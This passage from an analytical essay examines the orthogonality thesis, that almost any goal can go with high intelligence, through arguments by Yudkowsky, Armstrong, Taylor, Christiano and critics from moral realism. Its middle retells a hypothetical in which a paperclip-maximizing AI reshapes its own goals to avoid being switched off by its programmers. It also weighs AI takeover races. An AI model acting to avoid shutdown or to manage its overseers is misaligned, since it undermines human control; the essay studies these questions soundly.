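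This comparison also counts against the idea that the weak form is true by definition. The claim "A highly intelligent agent could believe almost anything" has the same structure, and it is doubtful at best. If intelligence constrains goals less than it constrains beliefs, that is a substantial fact about goals.

A defender can escape Geraschenko's dilemma by defining goal space as every goal that intelligent agents could pursue effectively if someone paid them. This definition doesn't mention what powerful agents want for its own sake, so the thesis is no longer a tautology. It also doesn't depend on which goals people have ruled out so far. It excludes circular preferences without a special exception, because aliens who preferred tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea couldn't settle on a result to pay for. The thesis is then that any goal agents could pursue for pay is one that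 some agent could pursue for its own sake. This claim has content, because a theorem of the kind Geraschenko expects might refute it. But a defender still needs some argument that there is no such theorem.

### What would refute the weak form?

Yudkowsky wants the thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition", so it must be possible for some discovery to refute it. A paperclip maximizer might be unable to see that paperclips are pointless, but this would refute the weak form only if the blind spot were so damaging that no highly intelligent paperclip maximizer could exist.

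The formal models of agents make it hard to show that some goals are impossible for an intelligent agent. They need absurd amounts of computing power, but they accept any utility function. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that someone who thinks, say, that all AIs will end up valuing all sapient life would have to claim that these designs can be made efficient enough for realistic use when the agent asks which policies protect sapient life, but not when it asks which policies lead to the most paperclips. He knows of no reason to expect such a difference, though that doesn't prove there is none.

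Whether the weak form is close to a truth of pure mathematics therefore depends on what "possible" means. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility. If an agent with unlimited computing power counts as possible, the models come close to proving the weak form, but they don't settle it for agents that have to fit inside the physical universe. Christiano thought the physical reading made more sense if Arbital's readers wanted to make forecasts. He also complained that the article offered no plausible way for the thesis to be false, and he suggested some himself. For instance, systems that simply want to spread their own influence might have a basic advantage over all others. His examples mostly threaten the strong form, but they are about how minds work, so definitions can't rule them out.

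### Obvious to whom?

The respondent to Belrose who preferred "extremely obvious" to "trivial" adds that the thesis is intended to be obvious. The respondent also finds the strong form pretty obvious, while Belrose calls it pretty obviously false. They disagreed partly because they read the strong form differently, since Belrose was thinking about how hard it is to train an AI to have a goal. But when two well-informed people find opposite answers obvious, neither can expect to persuade anyone else by calling their answer obvious.

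Christiano's view is useful here because he has no sympathy for the idea that a clever machine will automatically be kind. He thought that most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad news. Even so, he was surprised by how confident the people who had voted on Arbital's article were. He wouldn't have put 99% on even the weaker claim that leaves efficiency out. He thought the only robust argument for the thesis was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, and he found even that "a bit dicey".

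Another reply to the charge of triviality is that a claim can be informative, even if it seems obvious to some people, if serious people have denied it. Armstrong wrote his defence of the thesis mainly for philosophers who expect a sufficiently smart AI to find the right morality. But the usual example is Yudkowsky, who argued in the 1990s that a superintelligence would discover the meaning of life.

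Yudkowsky (1996), in the mailing-list message *Re: Vegetarianism and Ethics*, imagined a mind that reasons perfectly but starts out without valuing anything. He argued that it would still arrive at one goal. If some ultimate goal is worth pursuing, then finding out what it is must be a useful step towards it, so the mind would adopt the search as an "Interim Meaning of Life". Two years later he was asking for a "root supergoal produced by pure logic", because he distrusted the goals that evolution had given humans. Yudkowsky (1999) took up the subject at length in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, which he updated in 2000. A LessWrong post, *Real meaning of life has been found*, quotes the passage where he asks whether an AI with a "blank-slate goal system" could reason its way to any goals, and answers yes. The person who wrote the post still believes this and was looking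 for others who do.

Yudkowsky's later essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs a version from 1997 that was supposed to show that people should build a superintelligence. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let U(build) and U(refrain) be the value of building one and of not building one if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero. The expected advantage of building is then:

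*p* × [U(build) − U(refrain)] + (1 − *p*) × [0 − 0] = *p* × [U(build) − U(refrain)].

The second term is zero, so the value of *p* doesn't affect which choice is better, as long as it is above zero. Yudkowsky concluded that people should act as if life had a meaning and build a superintelligence to find out what it was, since humans had failed to. His answer to anyone who warned that the machine would wipe out humanity was that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right and there was no reason not to build the machine.

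The weak form supplies the possibility he left out, that the machine might wipe out humanity even though this was wrong. The formula shows only that *p* doesn't matter to the choice. To show that U(build) is larger than U(refrain), he also needed to assume that a superintelligence would do what is right. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, his next essay on the subject, he believed at the time that any superintelligence would do so automatically. He had assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to move every possible mind was the same thing as what people mean by "right".

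So the weak form contradicts something that a person who thought hard about superintelligence believed. But one could reject his argument without the weak form, as someone pointed out in the discussion of Belrose's charge. Yudkowsky himself notes that the calculation also works if every outcome has a value of 100, because the terms still cancel. The calculation treats value as a kind of substance that outcomes contain. A commenter on the LessWrong post asks why a mind with no goals would carry out the calculation at all. Long before the thesis had a name, Paul Hughes (1998) replied to Yudkowsky in *Singularity of another kind* that a supergoal from "pure logic" would be as arbitrary as any other product of evolved brains. Hughes preferred to stay alive, and doubted that more speed and complexity would necessarily make a machine wiser.

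Yudkowsky's own account of how he changed his mind doesn't begin with the thesis either. In 2000 it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and would probably still have wanted to live. He saw this as a small gap in a perfect theory, so he tried to work out how programmers could write a backup morality into a machine. Thinking through the details gradually made morality less mysterious to him. By January 2002 he was calling his old document "substantially outdated", though he still recommended it to a beginner (Yudkowsky, 2002, *Re: The Quest for the Purpose of Life*).

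His defenders can answer one of these objections, that the early argument never rules out paperclips as the meaning of life and so would equally justify turning the world into paperclips. They can reply that this is an objection only for someone who already takes a superintelligence devoted to paperclips seriously, and that the weak form is what requires people to do so. But rejecting the 1997 argument takes much less than the weak form. He had assumed that every superintelligence would do what is right, and a single possible exception is enough to refute that. According to the weak form, there are exceptions for almost every goal anyone could name.

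## Could some goals be impossible for a highly intelligent agent?

Armstrong writes in his 2013 paper that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false", because a few peculiar goals are incompatible with high intelligence. He thinks the thesis can exclude these goals, and he defends it in the rest of the paper. Some critics go much further, holding that certain things are objectively worth pursuing and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would see this and act on it. If they are right, no superintelligence could go on wanting only paperclips, and even the weak form of the thesis is false.

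### Goals that refer to the agent's own mind

Armstrong's simplest exception to the thesis resembles Bostrom's example of an agent that wants to be stupid. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent in the first place. The same problem applies to an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient.

A stranger exception comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel showed how to take any consistent set of formal rules that can handle basic arithmetic and construct a true statement, called its Gödel statement, that those rules can't prove. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. If the agent makes itself into that version, it can't prove the statement. So the goal conflicts with becoming more intelligent, though not obviously with any particular level of intelligence.

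Armstrong also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes twenty years to check. But he allows impossible goals. An agent could want to disprove a basic rule of logic. It would quickly realise that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which he says mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

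That leaves what he calls the restricted thesis, which is that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. Yudkowsky similarly excludes goals that dictate how an agent must think.

We can usually tell in advance whether a goal falls under these exceptions, by checking how complex it is and whether it mentions the agent's intelligence. Defenders therefore don't need to add a new exception whenever a goal turns out to be impossible, which would reduce the thesis to Geraschenko's tautology. Some cases are unclear, such as wanting to win a chess title by one's own skill, but making paperclips, curing malaria and causing as much pain as possible are clearly not exceptions. If someone proved that no highly intelligent agent could have one of these three goals, the thesis would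 be false even with the qualifier "more or less".

Armstrong argues that if no efficient agent in the real world could have some goal G, then a designer who wanted G could not build such an agent, even with unlimited intelligence and resources. A human society that spent a million years on the project would also fail, and no course of training or evolution could produce the agent by accident. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily hard to believe, but he admits that they all follow from the first one, so they add no independent evidence. Someone with a good argument that G is impossible should expect every attempt to fail.

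Armstrong's earlier draft of the paper gives a more constructive argument. Someone with a gun to their head will do almost anything, such as assembling cars or putting sharks into tanks, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong proposes putting the gunman and the victim into one machine. The gunman part can be quite stupid, because it only has to measure progress towards the goal G and punish the other part when there is too little. The whole machine then pursues G about as cleverly as a threatened agent would.

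A critic could reply that survival is still the only goal of the machine's clever part. But the machine as a whole passes Armstrong's informal test for having a goal, which is whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. The argument is weaker for a superintelligence. Armstrong considers having a large committee of human-level AIs check its work, but he accepts that this fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee. So the construction makes it hard to believe that a moderately intelligent machine couldn't pursue G, but it leaves open whether an extremely intelligent one could.

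### A machine that gives up its own goal

Another kind of counterexample involves an ordinary goal that an agent abandons because it is intelligent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, tell a story in which this happens to a paperclip maximizer:

1. Programmers build an AI of below-human intelligence that cares only about how many paperclips exist.
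2. The AI realises that it would make more paperclips if it were more intelligent, and raises itself to roughly human level.
3. The programmers worry that it will eventually turn them into paperclips. They also want the fame and fortune that it will bring them, so they ask it what would reassure them before they decide whether to switch it off.
4. The AI considers promising to look after them. But once it stopped fearing the switch it would have no reason to keep the promise, and the programmers would probably realise this.
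5. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.
6. Later it divides the weight equally between paperclips, the programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity, because other people might also fear it and switch it off.
7. When it is finally powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

The original machine would agree to stop caring only about paperclips because it could then expect more paperclips to be made. Suppose, for example, that it has a 10% chance of surviving if it doesn't change, and that it will make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if it survives. It can expect 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 tonnes. If the programmers are certain to leave a changed machine running, and that machine makes half as many paperclips as the original would if it survived, it can expect 500 tonnes.

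Miller and colleagues argue that the original machine can't always get the extra paperclips by keeping its old goal and copying the changed machine's behaviour, because that behaviour includes the change itself. They imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless you change your utility function. Pretending to change it won't help, because the villain can see inside your head.

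They think an agent will usually change its utility function only if it expects to do better by its old standard, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. In one of their examples, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips and lets everyone see this. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

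Häggström (2021) gives a shorter case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A more powerful AI orders the paperclip maximizer to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. It threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it can find if the maximizer refuses, and offers to build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The maximizer obeys because that results in more paperclips. Häggström adds that it would do so under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial theory designed partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

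Miller and colleagues say that their examples refute a "strong" orthogonality thesis but not a "weak" one, and they don't use these words as Yudkowsky does. Their strong thesis says that more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in *every* environment. Their weak thesis says that for each such combination there is *some* environment where it is possible. If *e* stands for an environment, the difference is again one of quantifiers:

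- their strong thesis: ∀*e* ∀*g* ∀*k*, an agent in *e* can combine goal *g* with intelligence *k*
- their weak thesis: ∀*g* ∀*k* ∃*e* such that an agent in *e* can combine *g* with *k*.

An AI far more powerful than everything around it has no reason to reassure anyone, so it can keep its goal. The weak form in Yudkowsky's sense therefore still holds, since it requires only that one such agent be possible. His strong form, which is about whether having such a goal would make an agent worse at thinking, is a little harder to judge. A villain who shoots anything that loves paperclips might spare an agent that makes them only for pay, and that agent might then make more paperclips than one that loves them. But the paperclip lover would fail because the villain shoots it, which doesn't show that it is worse at thinking.

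The examples count more against the independence reading. Miller and colleagues describe a world where many AIs compete for the resources they need to survive and don't cooperate to limit the competition. All have the same technology, and none can survive being even slightly less competitive than its neighbours. Suppose that each AI gives a fraction *p* of its utility function to influencing other agents and the remaining 1 − *p* to its original goals. If a higher *p* always brings in more resources, competition pushes *p* towards 1. The survivors might then all have nearly the same goals, and anyone who knew that an AI had survived there could guess a lot about what it wanted.

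The January 2020 draft by Miller and colleagues did not have "Strong" in its title, which made the result sound broader than it is. One reviewer worried that people would cite the paper as a counterexample to orthogonality when arguing against AI risk. Miller and colleagues added a sentence to the published abstract stating that nothing in the analysis weakens arguments about the risks. In the paper's story, the AI gives up most of its original goal but still uses enough resources on paperclips to have given trillions of people long and happy lives.

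### The argument from moral realism

Defenders of the thesis can concede that goals that mention the agent's intelligence are impossible, and that some agents would change their goals under threat. But they must hold that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible. Critics who say it is impossible usually believe in what Armstrong calls convergence, the view that all superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals.

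Armstrong makes this sound absurd by repeating an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. But a chess computer has no information about hunger, and the critics are talking about minds that understand nearly everything. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a 2023 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would work out that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its behaviour accordingly.

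The argument needs three premises, one about what exists, one about what intelligent minds know and one about what moves them:

- Some things are objectively worth pursuing, and making paperclips for their own sake is not one of them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover this.
- Any mind that discovered it would pursue those things instead of what it wanted before.

Bentham's Bulldog puts the probability of moral realism at about 85%, then raises it to 92.5% with a wager. If realism is false, nothing matters, so it may be reasonable to act as if realism is true anyway. Bentham's Bulldog gives this reasoning a 50% chance of being right, which leaves 15% × 50% = 7.5% for the case where realism is false and the wager fails. But the wager is about how people should act when they are unsure. It can't make objective values exist, and a superintelligence can't discover values that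 don't exist. The relevant figure is therefore 85%, and even Bentham's Bulldog still gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true.

The premise about knowledge doesn't follow from realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that moral realism doesn't guarantee that anyone can discover the moral facts. If those facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, everyone could be wrong about them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that an AI that took over the world would know calculus and that there can't be married bachelors, so it could presumably work out moral facts too.

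A commenter under the essay objected that false moral views don't seem incoherent in the way that false views about bachelors are. The commenter compared beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a fully coherent set of beliefs. On this picture, reasoning leads a thinker towards the nearest centre, but nothing marks out the true one. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning can also reveal deep new truths. That is possible, but it is hard to see how either side could prove its view of reasoning to the other.

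Defenders of the thesis don't need to win that dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a 2026 paper, notes that language models already show a high degree of moral understanding, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an AI with alien goals might get full marks on an ethics exam. So defenders can accept for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would know what is right. The argument against the thesis then depends on its premise about motivation, that seeing a reason to do something moves any intelligent mind to do it.

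### Does seeing a reason move every intelligent mind?

Bentham's Bulldog supports this premise with Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on future Tuesdays. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a fully rational person would give up this attitude, because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and that a fully rational AI would likewise give up the goal of making paperclips.

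The details of the case favour Bostrom, who used the same man as an example of someone intelligent. When the man chooses a painful operation on a Tuesday over a milder one on Wednesday, he knows that it will hurt more, that he is the one who will feel it, and that "Tuesday" is just a label in a conventional calendar. He has made no mistake that greater intelligence could correct. If Parfit is right that the man is still irrational, then someone can be irrational in this sense without lacking information or skill. Another commenter under the essay called it circular to assume that enough intelligence would remove this kind of irrationality.

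One could still criticize the man's planning. On Monday he makes choices that he will predictably regret on Tuesday, when he minds the pain as much as anyone. Perhaps a very intelligent agent couldn't tolerate such a conflict between its present and future preferences. But a paperclip maximizer wants the same thing every day, so this criticism wouldn't apply to it.

The essay also replies that skill at reaching goals is only one part of general rationality. It argues that there is no more reason to expect an AI to be rational only about means than to expect it to be rational about everything except black holes. This may be a fair point about what to expect, but the weak form isn't a claim about that. The comparison is also imperfect. A mind with a blind spot for black holes would get some of its physics wrong, and so might fail at tasks it cared about, but it isn't clear what a paperclip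 maximizer would get wrong by not caring about pleasure.

The same problem affects evidence from human beings. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, mentions Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg may be an exception. Armstrong lists brilliant people with appalling records, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician and terrorist Ted Kaczynski. Both are anecdotal. Even if Aaronson is right about the general pattern, a few exceptions are enough to show that human-level intelligence can go with very bad goals. We can infer little from these examples about minds far beyond the human level.

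### What moral internalists can say

In the *Analysis* paper, Dung credits Häggström with the argument that realism, moral internalism (which supplies the premise about motivation) and the denial of moral scepticism together imply that every superintelligence would be moral. Dung also cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of philosophers who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

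Many internalists also hold versions of the view that are too weak to support the argument. Some say that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence may be neither. Others say that moral judgments always provide some motivation, but that other desires can outweigh it. A machine that was slightly reluctant to kill people but had a much stronger desire for paperclips would still kill people if that produced more paperclips. Bostrom adds that a powerful system might have nothing that works like a human belief or desire, in which case a theory about how beliefs motivate people might not apply to it.

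Dung's main reply grants the strongest version of internalism. Strong internalists usually admit that there could be amoralists, people who could write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice but who feel no inclination to follow it. They deny only that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" is sincerely making a moral judgment. By the same reasoning, internalism allows that a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the superintelligence didn't mean what it said.

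Arbital has a list of the options for someone who believes that what is right must motivate every mind that understands it. Such a person could:

- look for a hidden flaw in the reasoning about paperclip maximizers
- deny that the maximizer is intelligent, even if it builds Dyson spheres
- deny that it truly understands what is right, even if it predicts everything people will say and think about morality
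- claim that its mind must be defective in a way that makes it less capable
- conclude that nothing is right, because no moral argument moves the maximizer
- accept that what is right doesn't move every mind.

The internalists Dung discusses deny that the machine truly understands morality. This preserves their definition, but the machine remains just as powerful, as it would if we refused to call it intelligent. Only a hidden flaw in the reasoning or a severe enough defect in the maximizer's mind could refute the weak form of the thesis.

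"Thick" notions of rationality can still be useful. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing and "intelligence" for skill at pursuing it. A designer might well want an AI to have both. But using one word for both wouldn't show that a machine can't have the skill without the wisdom.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to think that separating intelligence from goals is unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a plausible account of how animals became intelligent, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent thing must share their needs. Evolved needs, such as a tapeworm's, are also not obviously more moral than a desire for paperclips.

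### Kantian arguments

Immanuel Kant thought that every rational agent is bound by morality because it is rational, whatever it wants. The philosopher Alan Gewirth developed an argument of this kind in 1978, and Armstrong reports that the computer scientist András Kornai later applied it to AI. Roughly, the argument is that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being to succeed, and must therefore claim a right to them. The only basis for this claim is being an agent, so anyone who makes it must, to be consistent, respect the same right in every other agent.

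If this argument worked, a paperclip maximizer that killed people would be contradicting itself, and we might expect a highly intelligent mind to avoid contradictions. The weak step is the move from needing freedom to claiming a *right* to it. A paperclip maximizer needs people not to switch it off, but it can try to stop them without thinking they would be doing anything wrong, just as a chess player can try to keep a queen without thinking the opponent has a duty not to take it.

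Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, starts from Kant's idea of autonomy as the capacity to "give oneself the law", that is, to decide one's own goal. Totschnig argues that a general AI may well change its final goal as it comes to understand the world better, and that the usual argument against this, the argument from stability, rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors raised a similar challenge to Häggström, asking why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. If defenders say this about every agent that changes its mind, they make it true by definition that final goals survive reflection, and no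 observation could count against that claim. A better reply is that Totschnig and Lindenfors describe what some intelligent agents might do, while the weak form requires only one agent that wouldn't do it, which Totschnig's "may well" allows.

*Against Coercion* (2026) makes the bolder claim that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. But it also says that moral agents, unlike falling stones, can break the laws that apply to them, and that this is why people can blame or praise them. If a moral agent can break rules it knows, then knowing them doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A paperclip maximizer also may not be a moral agent in this sense.

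### Could power depend on the right goals?

Refuting the weak form would require showing that a mind can't become very powerful without acquiring certain goals. A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested how this might happen. Perhaps a mind can't improve itself beyond a certain point without "philosophical ability", a talent for solving confusing problems that nobody knows how to formalise. Perhaps the same talent also leads it to decide that one particular goal is the right one. Every mind beyond that point would then have that goal, and the argument wouldn't depend on redefining "intelligence".

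The commenter had some reasons for taking this seriously. How to make decisions and what to want are both questions about what one ought to do, and humans, unlike simple programs, use philosophical reasoning to answer both. Philosophers also dislike arbitrariness, so an ideal philosopher might conclude that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary.

Armstrong answered that one could just as well suppose that "mathematical ability" forces a goal on every advanced mind, and he asked why the word "philosophical" should make the idea more believable. Another commenter asked how avoiding arbitrary goals would help an agent get more of what it already knew it wanted. On this view, humans philosophise about their goals because they can't see them clearly. The first commenter replied that humans may not have definite goals at all, and neither persuaded the other. Armstrong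 was arguing only that convergence is very unlikely, not impossible, but the first commenter still thought "very unlikely" was too strong.

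## Are some goals harder than others to combine with high intelligence?

Someone can accept that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and still think that its goal would make it less capable. That view contradicts the strong form of the thesis, according to which an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could make them at least as well as any agent working for the aliens' money. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, rejected the strong form in 2024 when she defended what she calls the obliqueness thesis.

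The name plays on Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as axes at right angles. Taylor calls the opposite extreme the diagonality thesis, which holds that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She rejects both orthogonality and diagonality because she thinks agents tend to change what they want as they become more intelligent, but don't all end up wanting the same thing. She guesses that the true angle is about three degrees from the diagonal, though she admits that it isn't clear what question this guess answers.

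### How long is the program for a paperclip maximizer?

Taylor takes the strong form to imply a claim about the length of computer programs. If L(*x*) is the length of the shortest program for *x*, the claim is:

L(agent) ≈ L(intelligence) + L(goal) + *c*.

The constant *c* accounts for joining the two parts and is the same for every goal. A designer could write the intelligent part once and then attach any goal by adding little more than a description of it.

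Taylor thinks this sum is wrong because a goal can reuse parts of the machinery. Suppose a mind works by building certain mathematical structures and looking for things in the world that resemble them. Giving this mind a goal about those structures would take fewer extra lines of code than giving it a goal about bent wire.

Suppose, for illustration, that the machinery takes a million bits and that each of two goals takes 1,000 bits when written out separately. If one goal can reuse 800 bits of the machinery and the other can reuse none, the agent with the first goal takes 1,000,200 bits and the agent with the second takes 1,001,000. On one standard way of assigning probabilities to programs, each extra bit halves the probability, so the first agent is 2^800 times as likely as the second.

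Intelligence and goals would be far from independent if minds came from a lottery like that, but developers don't choose programs by lottery. The 800 bits also only make the agent with one goal shorter, and the paperclip maximizer is still no longer than the formula allows. Yudkowsky claimed that such an agent needs no special twist or complication. To refute that, a critic needs a goal whose agent is longer than the sum of its parts.

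### Does thinking change what an agent wants?

Taylor's argument from bounded rationality starts with two ideals. An ideal Bayesian reasoner adjusts all its probabilities correctly whenever it gets new evidence. An agent with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences ranks outcomes and gambles so consistently that a utility function describes its choices exactly. Both ideals take far too much computation in a complicated world, so agents of modest intelligence fall well short of them. More intelligent agents come closer, partly because inconsistency leaves an agent worse off, as it did the agent that paid to trade in a circle from juice to coffee to tea. Taylor concludes that it is hard to combine a tidy utility function with low intelligence, or muddled preferences with high intelligence.

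If she is right, the independence reading is false, since anyone who knows that an agent is extremely intelligent can expect its preferences to be fairly consistent. The argument may also exclude circular preferences at the highest levels of intelligence, which Yudkowsky was happy to leave out. But it doesn't favour one consistent goal over another, such as curing malaria over making paperclips. It also doesn't help the hired agent, because a dim agent that works for pay is presumably as muddled as an equally dim one that likes paperclips.

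She has a more technical version that uses logical induction, an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market in which a growing number of programs bet on the statements and a theorem prover settles the bets. The theorem prover can never settle some of the statements, and the odds on those can end up almost anywhere, so the algorithm isn't diagonal. But even those odds shift over time as the market makes them consistent with each other, and it is hard to know in advance which statements can never be settled. If a symbol in the statements stood for how valuable an outcome is, the odds on statements about value would shift too. The algorithm has no obvious part that could keep a goal the same while everything else improves.

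That is a fact about one design, like the fact that AIXI-tl can only have goals about its own sensory inputs. It would count against the strong form if every efficient design for a limited reasoner worked this way. Taylor doesn't show that, though she reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's institute, spent some time looking for a tidier Bayesian version of the algorithm without finding one.

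Her next argument is that an agent has to express its goal in terms of its ontology, the things it thinks exist. When it learns more physics, its ontology may no longer contain paperclips, only fields and particles, and it must then decide which arrangements of those count as paperclips. Taylor has studied the proposed methods of translating goals from an old ontology to a new one and finds them unsatisfying, though she would change her mind if someone found a good one. She suspects that paperclips are most natural as a goal at around human intelligence, and that a far more intelligent mind would find "paperclip" an odd category.

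If no such translation exists, even the weak form is doubtful, and human happiness is as hard to translate as paperclips are. If translation is possible but laborious, the hired agent can't entirely avoid the labour, because it has to work out what the aliens will count as a paperclip, though it can ask them. Taylor prefers to imagine that the payment comes in the far future and perhaps in another universe, which makes the hired agent's belief about the payment work much like a final goal. In that version, the hired agent also has to guess, so it loses its advantage over the other agent.

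Taylor also argues that reflection changes values by revealing symmetries, as when people notice that they have been treating similar cases differently. For instance, some people decide that a perfect copy of a person is still that person, or that they have been far too cautious about betting. She says that such conclusions are more common among people who have thought harder about the questions, and she expects a superintelligence to go further in the same direction. This is thin evidence, because people who spend years on these questions may have been unusual to begin with. The argument also applies mainly to complicated, inconsistent values like those of humans. A machine that counts every paperclip equally, wherever and whenever it exists, already has a goal that is about as symmetrical as a goal can be.

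None of these arguments shows that an agent would find it harder to make paperclips if it wanted them than if someone paid it to make them. They do make it plausible that keeping a goal fixed adds some difficulty, so it matters how much added difficulty is compatible with the strong form.

### How much efficiency can the maximizer lose?

Yudkowsky's 95% standard allows a paperclip maximizer to lose about 5% of its cognitive efficiency, while Christiano's stricter one requires the loss to shrink towards nothing. In the same comments on Arbital, Christiano said that if a loss of 50% were allowed, he would call the thesis "very likely" but still wouldn't be 99% confident.

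A permanent loss of 3% would leave the thesis true by Yudkowsky's standard and false by Christiano's. A permanent loss of 20% would make it false by both standards, though it would still pass the 50% test.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were choosing standards for different purposes. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether an AI with human values would be at a serious disadvantage in a race to take over the world or colonize other galaxies, and he thought 95% was close enough. Christiano worried about sloppy estimates. He wrote that it is easy to convince oneself that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. Researchers who aim for no loss at all are less likely to make that mistake.

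Christiano also described two ways a loss might arise. First, a powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which would spread at the expense of its goal unless it constantly suppressed them. An agent with simpler values could avoid this effort by letting its character drift. Second, the best learning algorithms may work only on sensory input, so an agent would have to use a fixed fraction of its resources to redirect them towards things in the outside world.

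Christiano's remaining suggestion is that even if an agent uses only a billionth of its storage for its goal, some parts of the agent will be too small to take the goal into account. If behaviour at that scale has to reflect the goal, agents with complicated goals must do slightly more work than agents with simple ones. He put less weight on any of these examples than on the general point that nobody really knows how such systems would work.

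If the strong form does fail, Christiano thought that human values were a much more likely casualty than paperclips, which are a simple goal.

He also gave a rough model of how much a small loss would matter. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Luck plays a large part. Each project's productivity follows a log-normal distribution with a spread of a factor of two, which means that a project one standard deviation above the typical level is twice as productive and a project one standard deviation below it is half as productive. Now give one project a 5% handicap:

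1. Subtract the logarithm of the normal project's productivity from the logarithm of the handicapped project's. On average, the result is ln 0.95 ≈ −0.051.
2. Each logarithm has a standard deviation of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The standard deviation of the difference between them is therefore √2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.980.
3. The handicapped project wins if the difference is above zero, which is 0.051 ÷ 0.980 ≈ 0.052 standard deviations above the average. This happens about 48% of the time.

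So the handicap lowers the project's chance of winning by about two percentage points. On the same assumptions, a project that was only half as productive would still win about 24% of the time.

The result depends on how much luck is involved. Christiano noted that a handicap matters more when there are more competitors, and over a long period if good and bad luck cancel out. For example, if the winner were the project with the higher average over 100 independent rounds, the project with the 5% handicap would win only about 30% of the time. Taking his other views into account, Christiano put the loss to the future at perhaps tenths of a percent and called it "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

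### Do the methods of building AI favour some goals?

The strong form describes the best agent that could exist, and engineers may be unable to build it. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge explains why engineers rarely keep goals and intelligence in separate parts. In a fully separated design, a world model predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function ranks the results, and a planner searches for the best plan. An engineer can replace the reward function without changing the rest.

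But planning from scratch at every step takes an enormous amount of computation. Many systems instead learn during training which actions tend to lead to reward, and then take those actions. This takes much less computation, but what the system has learned may be useless for a different reward. Some systems go further and learn only the facts about the world that affect their own reward, as in the early work on deep Q-learning, a method of training neural networks by trial and error. If someone later changes the reward, these systems lack the information they need.

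Millidge argues that every design has to trade speed against flexibility, and that nobody should expect advanced AI to be completely flexible. For example, a delivery driver who has memorized a single route is faster on it than one who navigates with a map of the whole city, but is lost anywhere else. Millidge thinks the future depends on how steep the trade-off is, because this will determine whether a few general systems or many specialized ones win out.

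This is a good argument against expecting one system to take on any goal immediately, but the strong form doesn't require that. Different systems could specialize in different goals, just as a different driver could have memorized a different route. If anything, the argument supports the strong form. A machine that will only ever want paperclips can specialize in making them, whereas a machine that makes them because aliens pay it to may have to stay flexible in case the aliens start paying for something else. When readers objected that the thesis had always been about what engineers could design, Millidge agreed that he needed another name for his subject and suggested "well factoredness".

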